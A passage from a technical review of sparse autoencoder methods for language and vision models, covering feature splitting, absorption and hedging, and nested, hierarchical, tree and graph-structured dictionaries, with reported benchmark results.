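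The latents for years show that a range does not have to split into neighbouring pieces. Some fired on every tenth year, according to its last digit, while others carried information about the decade. The year 1987 can therefore belong both with other years ending in 7 and with the rest of the 1980s. Neither group contains the other, so a map from fine to coarse is ambiguous in the same way as for the Golden Gate Bridge.

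Matching latents by direction is also a poor way to find the pieces. The team took three latents each for colours, days and temperature, and compared five similarity scores. Ising couplings and how often one latent fires when another does grouped the latents most clearly, while cosine similarity of directions and correlation of activation strengths failed to group them. The test covered only nine latents, but there is reason to expect matching by direction to fail on a circle, because pieces on opposite sides have opposite directions.

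Different SAEs matched more closely on manifolds than on individual latents. Their decoder directions aligned only weakly, as did their activations on random text, but their activations aligned strongly when Bhalla and colleagues compared them on a single manifold. This fits the earlier finding on artificial data that a plane can be reproducible when the directions within it are not. The researchers still consider it unreliable to reassemble manifolds from a trained SAE, because dilution mixes positive and negative couplings within one group.

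### Learning the subspace as one unit

Dalili and Mahdavi propose a subspace-aware SAE whose basic unit is a group of latents rather than a single latent. The encoder computes a vector with a few entries for each group, and the SAE keeps the s groups whose vectors have the largest norms. Within an active group, the entries can be positive or negative and have no sparsity penalty. A separate penalty shrinks directions that the group doesn't need. One group with two directions can represent a whole circle, so splitting the circle into arcs has no benefit. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the best solution uses one group when the data contains a single feature spread evenly over a sphere in its subspace, but the proof doesn't extend to several features at once.

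On GPT-2 Small, they used 4,096 groups of six directions, with 20 groups active per token. This gives 24,576 directions in total and 120 active values per token, the same as the ordinary TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs in the comparison.

| Measure | Subspace-aware SAE | Best of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Full absorption of first letters | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Mean absorption in ten families, such as weekdays and colours | 23.9% | 46.4% |
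| Accuracy in identifying the family member from at most six numbers | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Prediction quality kept after reconstruction | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Accuracy of written descriptions in predicting activity | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The first-letter result is the fairer of the two absorption comparisons because it scores single coordinates for every SAE. The family measure favours the new method because it scores a whole group against individual latents. The loss in prediction quality is about four times that of the best ordinary SAE, although it looks small.

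The clearest result on splitting itself comes from artificial data. When Dalili and Mahdavi reduced the number of active latents in a TopK SAE from 64 to 32, the number of latents that shared most of a 16-dimensional feature rose from about 32 to about 647, while the number for a four-dimensional feature stayed near 8. A tight limit on active latents can therefore split a large subspace into hundreds of pieces without splitting a small one further, as the covering argument suggests.

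In Mistral-7B, 77 latents of an ordinary SAE met the researchers' criterion for responding to month names, as did eight groups of the subspace-aware SAE. One of those groups contained the months in a complete ring. Removing the part of the activation in the selected group's subspace lowered the probability of a month name from 86.1% to 40.9%, whereas removing other subspaces barely changed it. The group matters to the model's predictions, but it doesn't hold everything the model represents about months.

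Such a group is the coarse unit and a position inside it is the fine one, so the design defines the map between them. It is still unclear which quantities belong in the same group. One group in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in a separate region, and a different group size might well divide them differently. Block-sparse featurizers, a related approach to visual manifolds, also treat a block of directions as one unit.

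### Curves from ordinary features

Peng and colleagues argue that manifolds are compatible with ordinary atomic features, because correlated activations alone can produce a curve. From their Gemini dictionary of 131,072 latents, they selected 12 related to months and recorded their strengths on all 366 dates of a leap year. Plotting the dates by these strengths, without using the latents' directions, recovered the manifold seen in the original embeddings. The same method worked with eight colour latents and 374 colours written as hex codes. The colour latents also fired on text and paintings featuring the same colours, so they respond to more than patterns in the codes.

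The demonstration shows that a curve doesn't require related directions. It is weaker evidence that the latents are atoms, partly because the researchers chose both sets of latents by inspection. Latents that tile a range would also trace it through their strengths, and Bhalla and colleagues point out that any SAE with good reconstruction must preserve the geometry somehow. If the latents are atoms, the same ones should reappear in wider dictionaries and with other seeds, as the recovery principle predicts for common features. Dates give an independent reason to expect 12, since each contains the name of a month. Hex codes contain no colour names, so eight is harder to justify.

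The atomic theory also doesn't guarantee a unique set of atoms for a continuous quantity. Suppose the points on a circle share an extra component, which moves the circle away from the origin. Three directions, at the corners of a triangle drawn around the circle, can reconstruct every point exactly with positive strengths. Rotating the triangle gives three other directions that work as well. Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem doesn't exclude this, because it assumes that atoms occur in every combination. If the triangle is slightly too large to touch the circle, every point uses all three atoms, so the other combinations never occur.

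## Dictionaries nested inside one another

A subspace-aware SAE defines its coarse and fine units in advance, so nobody has to match them after training. Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues describe in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, do something similar with whole dictionaries. One large dictionary contains several smaller ones, and each smaller one has to reconstruct the activations using only its own latents.

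### Training every prefix to work alone

The latents have a fixed order. The first m₁ of them form the smallest dictionary, the first m₂ form the next, and so on up to the full width. For Gemma-2-2B, the researchers used five levels with 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. A training step works like this:

1. The encoder computes the strengths of all 65,536 latents, and BatchTopK keeps the largest ones across the batch.
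2. The decoder adds the bias to the contributions of the first 2,048 latents. The squared error of this reconstruction is the first term of the loss.
3. The decoder adds the contributions of the next 4,096 latents, which gives a second reconstruction and a second error. It does the same for the other three levels.
4. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights to lower the sum of the five errors.

In symbols,

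loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₅‖²

where x̂ᵢ is the reconstruction from the first mᵢ latents. (There is also a small auxiliary term that keeps latents from going permanently silent.) An ordinary SAE has only the last of the five errors. Computing all five made training about 50% slower.

The first level has few latents and has to reconstruct every input, so its most useful latents are those that help often. Suppose a latent for female words lowers the error by 1 on 1% of tokens, and a latent for the name Lily lowers it by 1 on 0.02%. The first reduces the total error 50 times as much, so Lily will probably get a latent only at a later level. In a Matryoshka SAE with 36,864 latents, an average of 32 were active per token, and about 22 of those came from the first 2,304 latents, or 6% of the dictionary.

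### Why the parent latent keeps firing

The parent and child features f₁ and f₂ from the derivation of absorption show how nesting changes the incentives. Suppose the first level has only the parent latent and the second level adds the child latent. The full dictionary still reconstructs f₁ + f₂ perfectly for any degree of absorption δ. At the first level, however, the parent latent contributes (1 − δ)f₁ and nothing makes up the difference, so the squared error is

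‖(f₁ + f₂) − (1 − δ)f₁‖² = 1 + δ²

The 1 comes from the missing child feature, and the δ² comes from absorption. If each level also has an L1 penalty, the two penalties add up to λ(3 − 2δ). The total loss is lowest at δ = λ, whereas an ordinary SAE would reach δ = 1. With λ = 0.1, the parent latent loses a tenth of its strength when the child is present.

BatchTopK has no such penalty, but turning off the parent would make room for another latent. Suppose the parent is in the first of five levels and the child, which has absorbed it, is in the last. Turning off the parent then raises the error by 1 at each of the first four levels. If the replacement is also in the last level, it can lower only the fifth error, and would have to do so by more than 4 to reduce the total error, whereas in an ordinary SAE any improvement would be enough.

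This protection works only when a boundary between levels separates parent and child. If both are among the first 2,048 latents, all five reconstructions include both, and the incentive for absorption is as strong as before. Drawing new level sizes at random for each batch sometimes places a boundary between almost any two latents. Bussmann and colleagues tried this on Gemma-2-2B, but it did slightly worse than fixed levels on some measures.

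### Female words, Lily and Sue

The clearest example of a preserved parent comes from a four-layer language model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The researchers first trained ordinary SAEs of several widths. In the SAE with 300 latents, latent 65 fires on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. The SAE with 1,000 latents has a similar latent, but it doesn't fire on "Lily" or "Sue" because separate latents for those names have absorbed them.

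A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents and the same average sparsity kept the broad latent for female words intact. It also had latents for Lily and Sue, and one for female names in general that fired on all of them. The name Lily therefore activates at least two broader latents, one for female names and one for female words. The researchers chose this example by hand, so it shows that nested training can preserve a broad latent but not how often it does.

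They also tested the method on artificial data with 20 features arranged in a tree. An ordinary SAE absorbed parents into their children, while a Matryoshka SAE recovered nearly all the features cleanly. The test was favourable because the SAE had exactly as many latents as there were features and the researchers set its sparsity to the true average.

### Results on Gemma-2-2B

For the larger test, Bussmann and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens' worth of activations from layer 12 and compared the result with six other types of SAE. With 40 active latents per token, the comparison with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE was as follows:

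| Measure | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Reconstruction is only slightly worse. When the researchers put the reconstructed activations back into the language model, its predictions were about as good with either SAE, at least at higher k.

The other results also favour nesting, though less decisively. In sparse probing, the researchers picked the single best latent for each of 35 yes-or-no questions about a text, such as its language or its author's profession. Matryoshka SAEs beat BatchTopK SAEs at every sparsity and did best of all the SAE types when few latents were active. An earlier forum post on the method, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*, reported mixed results on probing.

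They also did best on two tests of concept erasure, Targeted Probe Perturbation and spurious correlation removal. The first was unreliable at its standard settings in Chanin's audit. The second starts with a classifier trained on data in which two properties, such as profession and gender, always go together. The researchers remove the latents for gender and check whether the classifier now gets the profession right.

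The large drop in absorption was measured on spelling, as Shi and colleagues point out. Models that play chess and Othello allow a different test, because the correct features of the board are known. On these models, Matryoshka SAEs matched the other types with up to about 150 active latents and did slightly worse above that. This is a reason to doubt that the gain on first letters carries over to every kind of feature. However, 150 active latents is a lot for the chess model, whose activation vectors have only 512 entries.

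The person training the SAE chooses how many levels it has. With three levels instead of five, the SAE behaved more like an ordinary one, with better predictions but more absorption. With ten, absorption fell slightly, but predictions and interpretability scores got worse. These results are not evidence that the model itself has five levels of generality.

### What nesting guarantees

Every latent in the coarse dictionary is also in the fine one, with the same encoder row, bias and direction. Latent 500 is the same latent at every level, so nobody needs a similarity score to find its counterpart, and differences between random seeds can't get in the way. It also fires on the same inputs at every level. After training, BatchTopK uses one fixed threshold, and whether a latent passes it doesn't depend on the other latents. (A version that picked the k strongest latents separately at each level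 would lose this property.)

But this map goes from coarse to fine, the opposite direction from a projection. Of the 65,536 latents in the Gemma dictionary, 63,488 (97%) lie outside the first level, and the SAE stores no link from any of them to a parent among the first 2,048.

The order of the latents doesn't show which latents are children of which either. A latent in the second level may be a child of one in the first, or it may represent an unrelated feature that was less useful for reconstruction. A very common word could get a latent in the first level, while a broad but rare subject gets one only in the last. A latent's level therefore reflects how much it reduces the reconstruction error, which is only loosely related to how general it is.

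Researchers have to infer the links between parents and children. Nesting makes firing patterns more useful for this, because the parent still fires on its children's tokens. It may make directions less useful, because absorption leaves a trace of the parent's direction in the child, and nested training removes most of that trace. In the artificial data, each latent of the Matryoshka SAE had almost no similarity to any feature but its own, so a search by cosine similarity would not connect parents with children.

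Inferred links can also be ambiguous. Bussmann and colleagues drew trees of latents across their ordinary TinyStories dictionaries by adapting the masked cosine similarity from *Towards Monosemanticity*. They made the measure directional by computing it only over tokens on which the finer latent fires, and scaled it by the ratio of the two latents' maximum strengths. They linked two latents when the result exceeded 0.6. If both latents have the same constant strength, a link requires the coarse latent to fire on more than 36% of the fine latent's tokens. This is stricter than the 16% in the original graph, but it still allows a link when the coarse latent is inactive on most of those tokens.

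Some fine latents had several parents by this test, and the team kept only the strongest link to make the picture readable. Nested training wouldn't remove this ambiguity, since a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge would still have two plausible parents.

### Hedging in the inner levels

Nested training relies on the inner levels learning clean parent features, but each inner level is in effect a narrow SAE. Chanin and colleagues argue in *Feature Hedging* that the inner levels are therefore likely to mix correlated features, as other narrow SAEs do. On this view, Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging.

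The earlier example of dogs at (1, 0.5, 0) and cats at (1, 0, 0.5) shows how this can affect both levels. Suppose the first level has one latent and the full dictionary has three. If the first latent lies along the pure "pet" axis, it leaves a squared error of 0.25. The mixture (1, 0.25, 0.25) leaves only 0.125, so training moves the latent toward the mixture. The remainder is (0, 0.25, −0.25) for dogs and the reverse for cats, and the other two latents can point in those directions. They then represent "dog rather than cat" and "cat rather than dog", and no latent has the direction for pet, dog or cat. The hierarchy still looks correct, because the full dictionary reconstructs both animals perfectly and its fine latents fire only where the coarse one does.

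Zhang reaches a compatible conclusion in a theoretical analysis of parents and children. The argument that a first level with one latent will learn the parent's direction holds only under an extra assumption, such as suitably centred data. Even then, nesting disadvantages the children. If k children are active, each adding α to the parent's direction, their latents stop being worthwhile once the penalty per active latent exceeds α², which is half the limit for an ordinary SAE when two children are active.

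Chanin and colleagues propose to set the two problems against each other. Hedging adds a positive amount of the child feature to the parent latent's encoder row, and absorption adds a negative amount. They therefore give each level's error a weight:

loss = β₁‖x − x̂₁‖² + β₂‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + β₅‖x − x̂₅‖²

This is the standard Matryoshka loss when every weight is 1, and the loss of an ordinary SAE when every weight but the last is 0. Intermediate weights should let some absorption cancel some hedging.

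The first test used artificial data with one parent feature and three children, each present in 15% of the cases where the parent was. The SAE had one inner level with a single latent. A weight of 0.25 on that level gave nearly perfect latents, while much higher weights led to hedging and a weight of 0 led to absorption. Training started at the correct solution, so the test shows only whether the SAE stays there. When the children occurred at different rates (2%, 20% and 50%), no single weight avoided both problems for all three. The best weight, about 0.17, left slight hedging of the most common child and slight absorption of the rarest.

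On Gemma-2-2B, they used levels of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents and made each level's weight a fixed multiple of the next level's. A multiple of 0.75 gives weights of about 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1. With ten seeds for each setting, multiples near 0.75 beat both the standard Matryoshka SAE and the ordinary SAE on sparse probing, feature splitting and Targeted Probe Perturbation, and absorption stayed low. But spurious correlation removal worked better at higher multiples, and the researchers could not explain why it and Targeted Probe Perturbation, which test the same ability, gave conflicting results.

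Bussmann and colleagues had tried weights in proportion to the number of latents each level adds, which for their five levels is roughly a multiple of 0.5. Predictions improved, but absorption and spurious correlation removal got worse. The two experiments are consistent if the best weighting is only a little below equal. The best weighting probably also depends on the sizes of the levels. A first level of 128 latents should hedge much more than one of 2,048, so lowering its weight should help more.

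The same reasoning explains why training lets the outer levels' errors affect the inner latents, even though those errors push the latents towards absorption. The errors also counteract hedging. When Bussmann and colleagues blocked this influence, absorption fell at low k, but the language model's predictions, sparse probing and spurious correlation removal all got worse.

### Ordering the latents after training

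One can also get nested subsets from any ordinary dictionary by putting its latents in some order and keeping the first few thousand. Reordering the latents doesn't change the full reconstruction, so this requires no retraining. In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, Peter and Søgaard (2025) tested how well this works. They call an SAE a progressive coder if its first G latents give a good reconstruction for any G.

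They ranked latents by their average squared activation, which worked better than ranking them by how often they fire. Over the middle of the ranking, this average falls roughly as a power law with an exponent between −1.0 and −1.3, so a small share of the latents accounts for much of the total squared activation. They then compared ranked TopK SAEs with Matryoshka SAEs on layer 2 of Gemma-2-2B, using three levels of about 16,000, 33,000 and 66,000 latents. When they cut the dictionaries down, they reduced k in proportion.

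The Matryoshka SAE reconstructed the activations better at every size and preserved more of the language model's performance. But ranking did surprisingly well. The first 16,000 latents of the widest ranked SAE reconstructed better than a separate SAE of that size, and the first 16,000 latents of the middle SAE did better still. Peter and Søgaard attribute the middle SAE's advantage to feature splitting. When several latents together cover what one coarse latent would, each of them ranks lower.

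Splitting is also the main reason ranking latents can't replace nested training as a way to get coarse ones. If a wide dictionary has a latent for each punctuation mark but none for punctuation in general, reordering its latents won't produce a general punctuation latent. The first few thousand latents in the ranking are then the most active fine latents, and calling them a coarse dictionary would be misleading.

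The ranked SAE's latents were easier to interpret than the Matryoshka SAE's, though, as measured by how accurately a language model predicted their activations from written descriptions. Within the Matryoshka SAE, the correlation between predicted and real activations averaged 0.74 at the innermost level and 0.57 at the outermost. Bussmann and colleagues had found no such disadvantage, but they trained on ten times as many tokens and at a deeper layer, and they scored interpretability differently.

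### Nested dictionaries in use

Several groups have since adopted nested dictionaries. The largest release is Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in December 2025. It covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and its widest dictionaries have about a million latents (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025). *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses these dictionaries at widths of 16,000 and 262,000 to study the stability of sets of active latents. In computer vision, *CFM* (2026) trains a nested dictionary of 8,192 latents on image patches, and *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) applies the method to vectors representing users and items.

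The order of the latents has also been useful for training other models. McDougall and colleagues trained models that span several layers, using the first latents from each layer's SAE as a starting point. Simply joining these latents gave many duplicates, because the same concept had a latent in several layers. They therefore went through the layers in order and skipped latents that closely resembled ones they had already chosen.

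A smaller release is better for studying very coarse latents. *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs* describes dictionaries, trained on three Gemma models, whose first two levels have only 128 and 512 latents, so that researchers can see which features an SAE learns first. One early latent in Gemma-2-2B responds very noisily to prepositions and conjunctions such as "because". The post suggests that hedging may have damaged such latents.

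Gemma Scope 2 may have no latents this broad. McDougall and colleagues penalised frequent latents strongly enough to eliminate any that fired on more than 10% of tokens. A feature present on a fifth of all tokens, as nouns might be, therefore can't have a single latent that covers every case, even if the nested loss would favour one. Their list of open problems includes whether Matryoshka SAEs help resolve feature splitting.

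## Dictionaries with explicit parent and child links

Nested training can keep a broad latent intact, but it doesn't record which fine latents belong to it. Several newer designs store those links in the SAE itself, usually by letting a child latent fire only when its parent does, which guarantees inclusion. The stored links map fine latents to coarse ones without any matching, but they may not correspond to anything in the language model.

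### A child as its parent plus a difference

The earliest of these designs relies on a claim from *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park et al., 2024). In that paper's account, a model's vector for "corgi" is its vector for "dog" plus a perpendicular vector for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. The distinguishing vectors for all the breeds lie in a low-dimensional space, where each breed is one corner of a shape.

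Suppose "dog" is (2, 0, 0), and the differences for corgis and greyhounds are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The two breeds are then (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1). Both differences are at right angles to the dog direction, so specifying the breed doesn't change how strongly the model represents "dog", and a detector that measures along that direction reads 2 for both breeds. If the difference for corgis were (−1, 1, 0), the detector would read 1 for corgis.

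A latent that stores only the difference has a cosine similarity of 0 with its parent, so comparing directions can't link the two, which is a good reason to store the link. But this perpendicularity doesn't determine the parent's direction. In the earlier example of pets, the difference between dogs and cats is perpendicular to both the pure "pet" axis and the hedged direction (1, 0.25, 0.25).

### A small dictionary behind each latent

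Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, built the sum of parent and difference into a hierarchical SAE, or H-SAE. It processes an activation vector x as follows:

1. A top-level encoder computes the strengths of the coarse latents and keeps the 32 largest.
2. Each of these 32 latents opens a small SAE of its own, with 16 or 64 sub-latents. A matrix first maps x into that SAE's private space, which has only four or eight dimensions.
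3. The small SAE keeps its single strongest sub-latent, since a dog belongs to one breed at a time. A second matrix maps the result back to the full space.
4. The H-SAE adds up all the contributions.

In symbols,

x̂ = Σ (zⱼdⱼ + Uⱼsⱼ)

where the sum runs over the 32 active coarse latents, zⱼdⱼ is the contribution of latent j itself, sⱼ is the output of its small SAE and Uⱼ maps that output back. For a corgi, the first term would be "dog" and the second "corgi, given dog".

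The small SAEs add 262,144 sub-latents to the dictionary but little computation, because most of them don't run on a given input. Activation vectors in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 entries, so encoding one with a top level of 16,384 latents takes about 38 million multiplications. Mapping into and out of 32 four-dimensional spaces adds about 0.6 million, less than 2%.

The loss has four terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + 0.1‖x − x̂_top‖² + 0.1 P₁ + 0.001 P₂

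Here x̂_top is the reconstruction from the coarse latents alone. The second term trains these latents to reconstruct well on their own, like the inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE, but with a tenth of the weight. P₁ penalises a coarse latent's encoder row for responding to another coarse latent's direction, and P₂ is an L1 penalty. The design adds a sub-latent's direction to its parent's, as in Park and colleagues' account, but none of these terms makes the two perpendicular.

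The gate also only partly prevents absorption. The "dog" latent has to fire whenever its own corgi sub-latent does, but a separate coarse latent for corgis could still fire on those tokens instead of "dog".

Muchane and colleagues trained H-SAEs on a billion activation vectors from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, collected by running the model on Wikipedia articles in many languages. The H-SAEs reconstructed the vectors better than ordinary TopK SAEs that had as many latents as the H-SAEs had coarse latents. With 64 sub-latents per parent, an H-SAE matched an ordinary SAE that took four times as much computation. Part of this gain probably comes from using more latents per token, since an H-SAE can activate up to 32 sub-latents in addition to the 32 latents that an ordinary SAE activates.

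The H-SAE showed less absorption of first letters than ordinary SAEs, and its absorption rose more slowly with width. The coarse latents also depended less on language. The researchers translated 1,000 English passages and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token of each version. English and French versions shared an average of 3.8 of the eight in the H-SAE and 3.1 in the ordinary SAE.

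The evidence that the links make sense is mainly examples. One coarse latent for marriage has sub-latents for divorce, engagement and marriage, and one for question words has sub-latents for "what", "where" and "who". These examples show that some links are sensible, but not how common sensible links are.

### Letting training move the links

An H-SAE fixes the number of children per parent in advance. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) let the number vary. They also argue that a gate alone can't make a link meaningful. One of their latents has no clear meaning but fires on about 20% of tokens, and many unrelated latents fire only where it does. Another fires on expressions of time such as "weekdays" and "morning", but also weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat", so a latent for those political words passes as its child.

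They therefore add a reconstruction condition. A linear probe learns to separate the child's tokens from all others, and its direction stands in for the child's true direction. The score of a pair is

min(cos(probe, child), cos(probe, parent))

so it is high only if both latents' directions point towards what the child represents. The political latent gets a low score with the time latent as its parent, while latents for specific time expressions get high ones.

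A Tree SAE has two or four levels. Each latent has at most one parent, at an earlier level, and the SAE sets a child's strength to zero when its parent is inactive. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors after each level, as in a Matryoshka SAE. Cao and colleagues show why this helps in a simplified case with two latents. If the loss counts only the final error, the child can produce the whole reconstruction while the parent points in an irrelevant direction. If the parent also has to reduce the error by itself, it must point at least partly towards the child's feature.

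During training, the method periodically moves children that have stopped firing. It measures each parent's accumulated loss on the tokens where that parent fires, then distributes the children so that the smallest loss per child is as large as possible. For example, if seven children are divided among three parents with losses of 12, 6 and 3, the parents get four, two and one. At one level, 8% of the latents remained dead without these moves, and almost none did with them.

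This rule moves children to parents with error left to reduce, regardless of meaning. A relocated child acquires its meaning afterwards, from whatever its new parent's tokens have in common. Training therefore determines how many children each parent needs more directly than it determines which children belong under which parent.

For the main test, the researchers trained dictionaries of 24,576 latents on layer 5 of GPT-2 Small. They sampled 100 parents from each and counted a link as correct if both latents' directions were among the five closest to the child's probe. Tree SAEs had substantially more correct links than TopK, Matryoshka or matching pursuit SAEs. They roughly equalled Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, and reconstructed activations better. However, the link comparison favours Tree SAEs because they are trained to satisfy the same condition that defines a correct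 link.

Parents and children were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of about 0.04 where the parent always fired with the child. This only weakly supports the geometric account, because two random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.03, and the figure for an ordinary TopK SAE was 0.06.

### Several parents for one child

A tree can't represent the Golden Gate Bridge as belonging both to San Francisco and to tourist attractions. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, propose an adaptive graph SAE in which a latent can have no parent, one or several. It considers whole sets of parents instead of adding links one by one, because each of two parents might look adequate alone when one of them is redundant. A set P must pass three tests for a child c:

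- Its members must all fire together on most of the tokens where the child fires.
- Their combined contribution must resemble the child's, as measured by 1 − E‖z_c d_c − Σ z_p d_p‖² / E‖z_c d_c‖², where the sum runs over the parents in P and E is the average over the child's tokens.
- Adding the child to the parents must reduce the reconstruction error further, which rules out copies.

A set must also outperform its subsets and other candidates by a margin. If no set qualifies, the child has no parent. Training then continues with an extra loss term based on the graph. The method also shifts content that children have absorbed back to their parents and adds latents where errors persist. It then recomputes every link and repeats the process until little changes.

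The second test conflicts with the geometry behind the H-SAE. If a child stores only a difference perpendicular to its single parent, the numerator is the sum of their squared strengths, and the score is negative. An adaptive graph SAE would therefore reject the kind of child that Park and colleagues describe. The words "parent" and "child" refer to different relations in the two designs.

The researchers first used artificial data with 24 features, of which eight had no parent, eight had one and eight had two. The adaptive graph SAE found all 24 features and all the correct parent sets. It also rejected 32 plausible but false links, such as links to grandparents. Trees cannot represent the eight features with two parents. Of the eight features with one parent, Tree SAE and HSAE, a tree-based design by Luo and colleagues, each got only two right.

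On layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, three tests checked the links on new text. The first measured whether a link still predicted when the latents fire, and the second measured whether the child still reduced the reconstruction error. In the third, a language model read descriptions of the latents and judged whether the relation was sensible, without being told which method had produced the link.

| Method | Sensible, one parent | Sensible, several parents | Passed all three tests |
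|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive graph SAE | 76.9% | 75.0% | 69.6% |
| HSAE | 56.9% | not allowed | 51.1% |
| Ordinary SAE, links added afterwards | 69.1% | 58.3% | 40.6% |
| Matryoshka SAE, links added afterwards | 30.4% | 35.0% | 25.4% |
| Tree SAE | 23.3% | not allowed | 18.8% |

The last column overstates the adaptive graph SAE's advantage, because the first two tests closely resemble the criteria it uses to choose its links. The language model's judgments are more independent of those criteria, and by that measure the adaptive graph SAE leads an ordinary SAE by about 8 percentage points for single parents and 17 for several.

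Tree SAE's last place is hard to reconcile with its success in its own paper because the two papers use different language models and tests, and each new design scores best on the test its inventors chose.

Even this method links only 23% of the latents in the final dictionary to a broader parent latent, and about a quarter of those have more than one parent. Another 12% are parents without parents of their own, and the remaining 65% have no links.

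The most detailed example is a latent for mentions of an appellant in a lawsuit. Its three parents respond to appellate proceedings, forms of the word "appeal", and parties in litigation. All three fire on 91% of the tokens where the child fires, and the child fires on 99% of the tokens where all three do. With fitted weights, the parents together account for 55% of the child's contribution, compared with 45% for the best pair and 25% for the best single parent.

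This is good evidence that the child needs all three. It also fits Till's view that fine latents represent common combinations. Adding the child lowers the reconstruction error by about 6% of the total, but the child may not represent a separate feature of the model.

### Two routes without stored links

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa et al., 2025) introduced matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time instead of computing all the strengths at once, as an ordinary encoder does. The encoder picks the latent whose direction best fits the activation vector, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the process on the remainder. After each subtraction, the remainder is perpendicular to the direction just used. This leaves little for a near-copy of that latent to explain, but doesn't affect a latent for a difference perpendicular to that direction.

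Matching pursuit suits the geometry of "dog" plus "corgi, given dog", but it doesn't necessarily select the broad latent first. Suppose the dictionary has directions (1, 0) for dogs and (0.8, 0.6) for corgis. If the input is (0.8, 0.6), the corgi direction matches it exactly, so matching pursuit selects that direction and stops, and the dog latent doesn't fire.

In tests by other groups, these SAEs reconstruct very well but give poor hierarchies. Cao and colleagues found that these SAEs reconstructed best of those compared but had more absorption and splitting than TopK SAEs. On artificial data, however, the SAE of Costa and colleagues recovered a hierarchy that ordinary and Matryoshka SAEs did not.

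Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, keep the ordinary encoder and add a penalty for using similar latents inconsistently across a batch of inputs. For each latent i, the method finds the latent j with the closest direction and charges

cos²(i, j) · (‖zᵢ‖ + ‖zⱼ‖)

where ‖zᵢ‖ is the length of the list of latent i's strengths over the batch, and negative cosines count as zero. Suppose one latent fires with strength 1 on 100 inputs. Its list has length 10. If two latents with almost the same direction handle 50 inputs each, their lists have a combined length of about 14.1, so the penalty is lower with one latent. An L1 penalty adds up to 100 either way.

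The guarantee for absorption is conditional. In an analysis of one parent and one child, the penalty reduces the degree of absorption to 1/(1 + √R) but no further, where R is the parent's total squared strength on inputs without the child, divided by the total squared strength of the child's own part. Jin and colleagues measured a median R of about 82 in 4,555 absorbing pairs, which would leave a degree of absorption of about 0.1. In 88% of the pairs, absorption was above the level at which the penalty starts to reduce it.

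On Gemma-2-2B, the penalty reduced both splitting and absorption without harming reconstruction. Matryoshka SAEs reduced them further but reconstructed less well. The penalty does not produce a map between levels, because it discourages redundant latents without recording how the remaining ones are related.

### An independent evaluation on images

With each group using its own test, a comparison by outsiders is especially useful. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, derived seven requirements from research on taxonomies and SAEs, each with a measure that needs no labels:

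| Requirement | Measure |
|---|---|
| A latent represents one recognisable concept | How similar the images that activate it are |
| A child is more specific than its parent | Whether the child's images are more alike than the parent's |
| Siblings are related | Similarity between the siblings' typical images |
| An active child implies an active parent | Share of the child's images on which the parent fires |
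| The parent is at least as strong as the child | Share of images activating both on which this holds |
| An active parent usually has an active child | Share of the parent's images on which any child fires |
| Parent and child strengths rise together | Rank correlation between the parent and its strongest child |

The researchers tested six types of SAE, each with about 6,144 latents and 64 active at a time. The SAEs took their inputs from CLIP (a network trained to match images with captions), DINOv2 (trained on images alone) and the image tokens of the language model Gemma-4 E2B. Most SAEs store no links between latents. For these, the researchers linked two latents as parent and child if at least 90% of the child's total activation occurred on images where the parent also fired. They then removed very small groups, links that skipped a generation, and latents with very many children.

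On CLIP, the results were as follows, averaged over three seeds:

| SAE type | Variance left unexplained | Latents in the hierarchy | Links | Latents at the third level or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 11.0% | 2,120 | 3,011 | 80 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 10.7% | 1,012 | 1,683 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 11.2% | 3,341 | 6,170 | 1,147 |
| EWG-SAE | 13.6% | 974 | 2,641 | 3 |
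| Matching pursuit | 6.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H-SAE | 11.5% | 6,137 | 5,776 | 0 |

EWG-SAEs apply different sparsity penalties to different groups of latents. The nested-sparsity SAE uses one dictionary and learns to reconstruct its input with 64 active latents, with 128, and so on. It was the only SAE type with many latents below the second level.

A tree always has fewer links than latents. All four graphs that the researchers built after training, apart from the empty one, have more links than latents, so many latents must have several parents. This supports Shen and colleagues' case against trees, although the rule counts joint firing, so some links could be accidental.

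The ordinary TopK SAE did surprisingly well on meaning, as its children were usually more specific than their parents and siblings were related. It did worse on firing, as parents often fired with no active child and their activation strengths were inconsistent with their children's. The nested-sparsity SAE did better on these measures, while the EWG-SAE was no better than TopK and often slightly worse.

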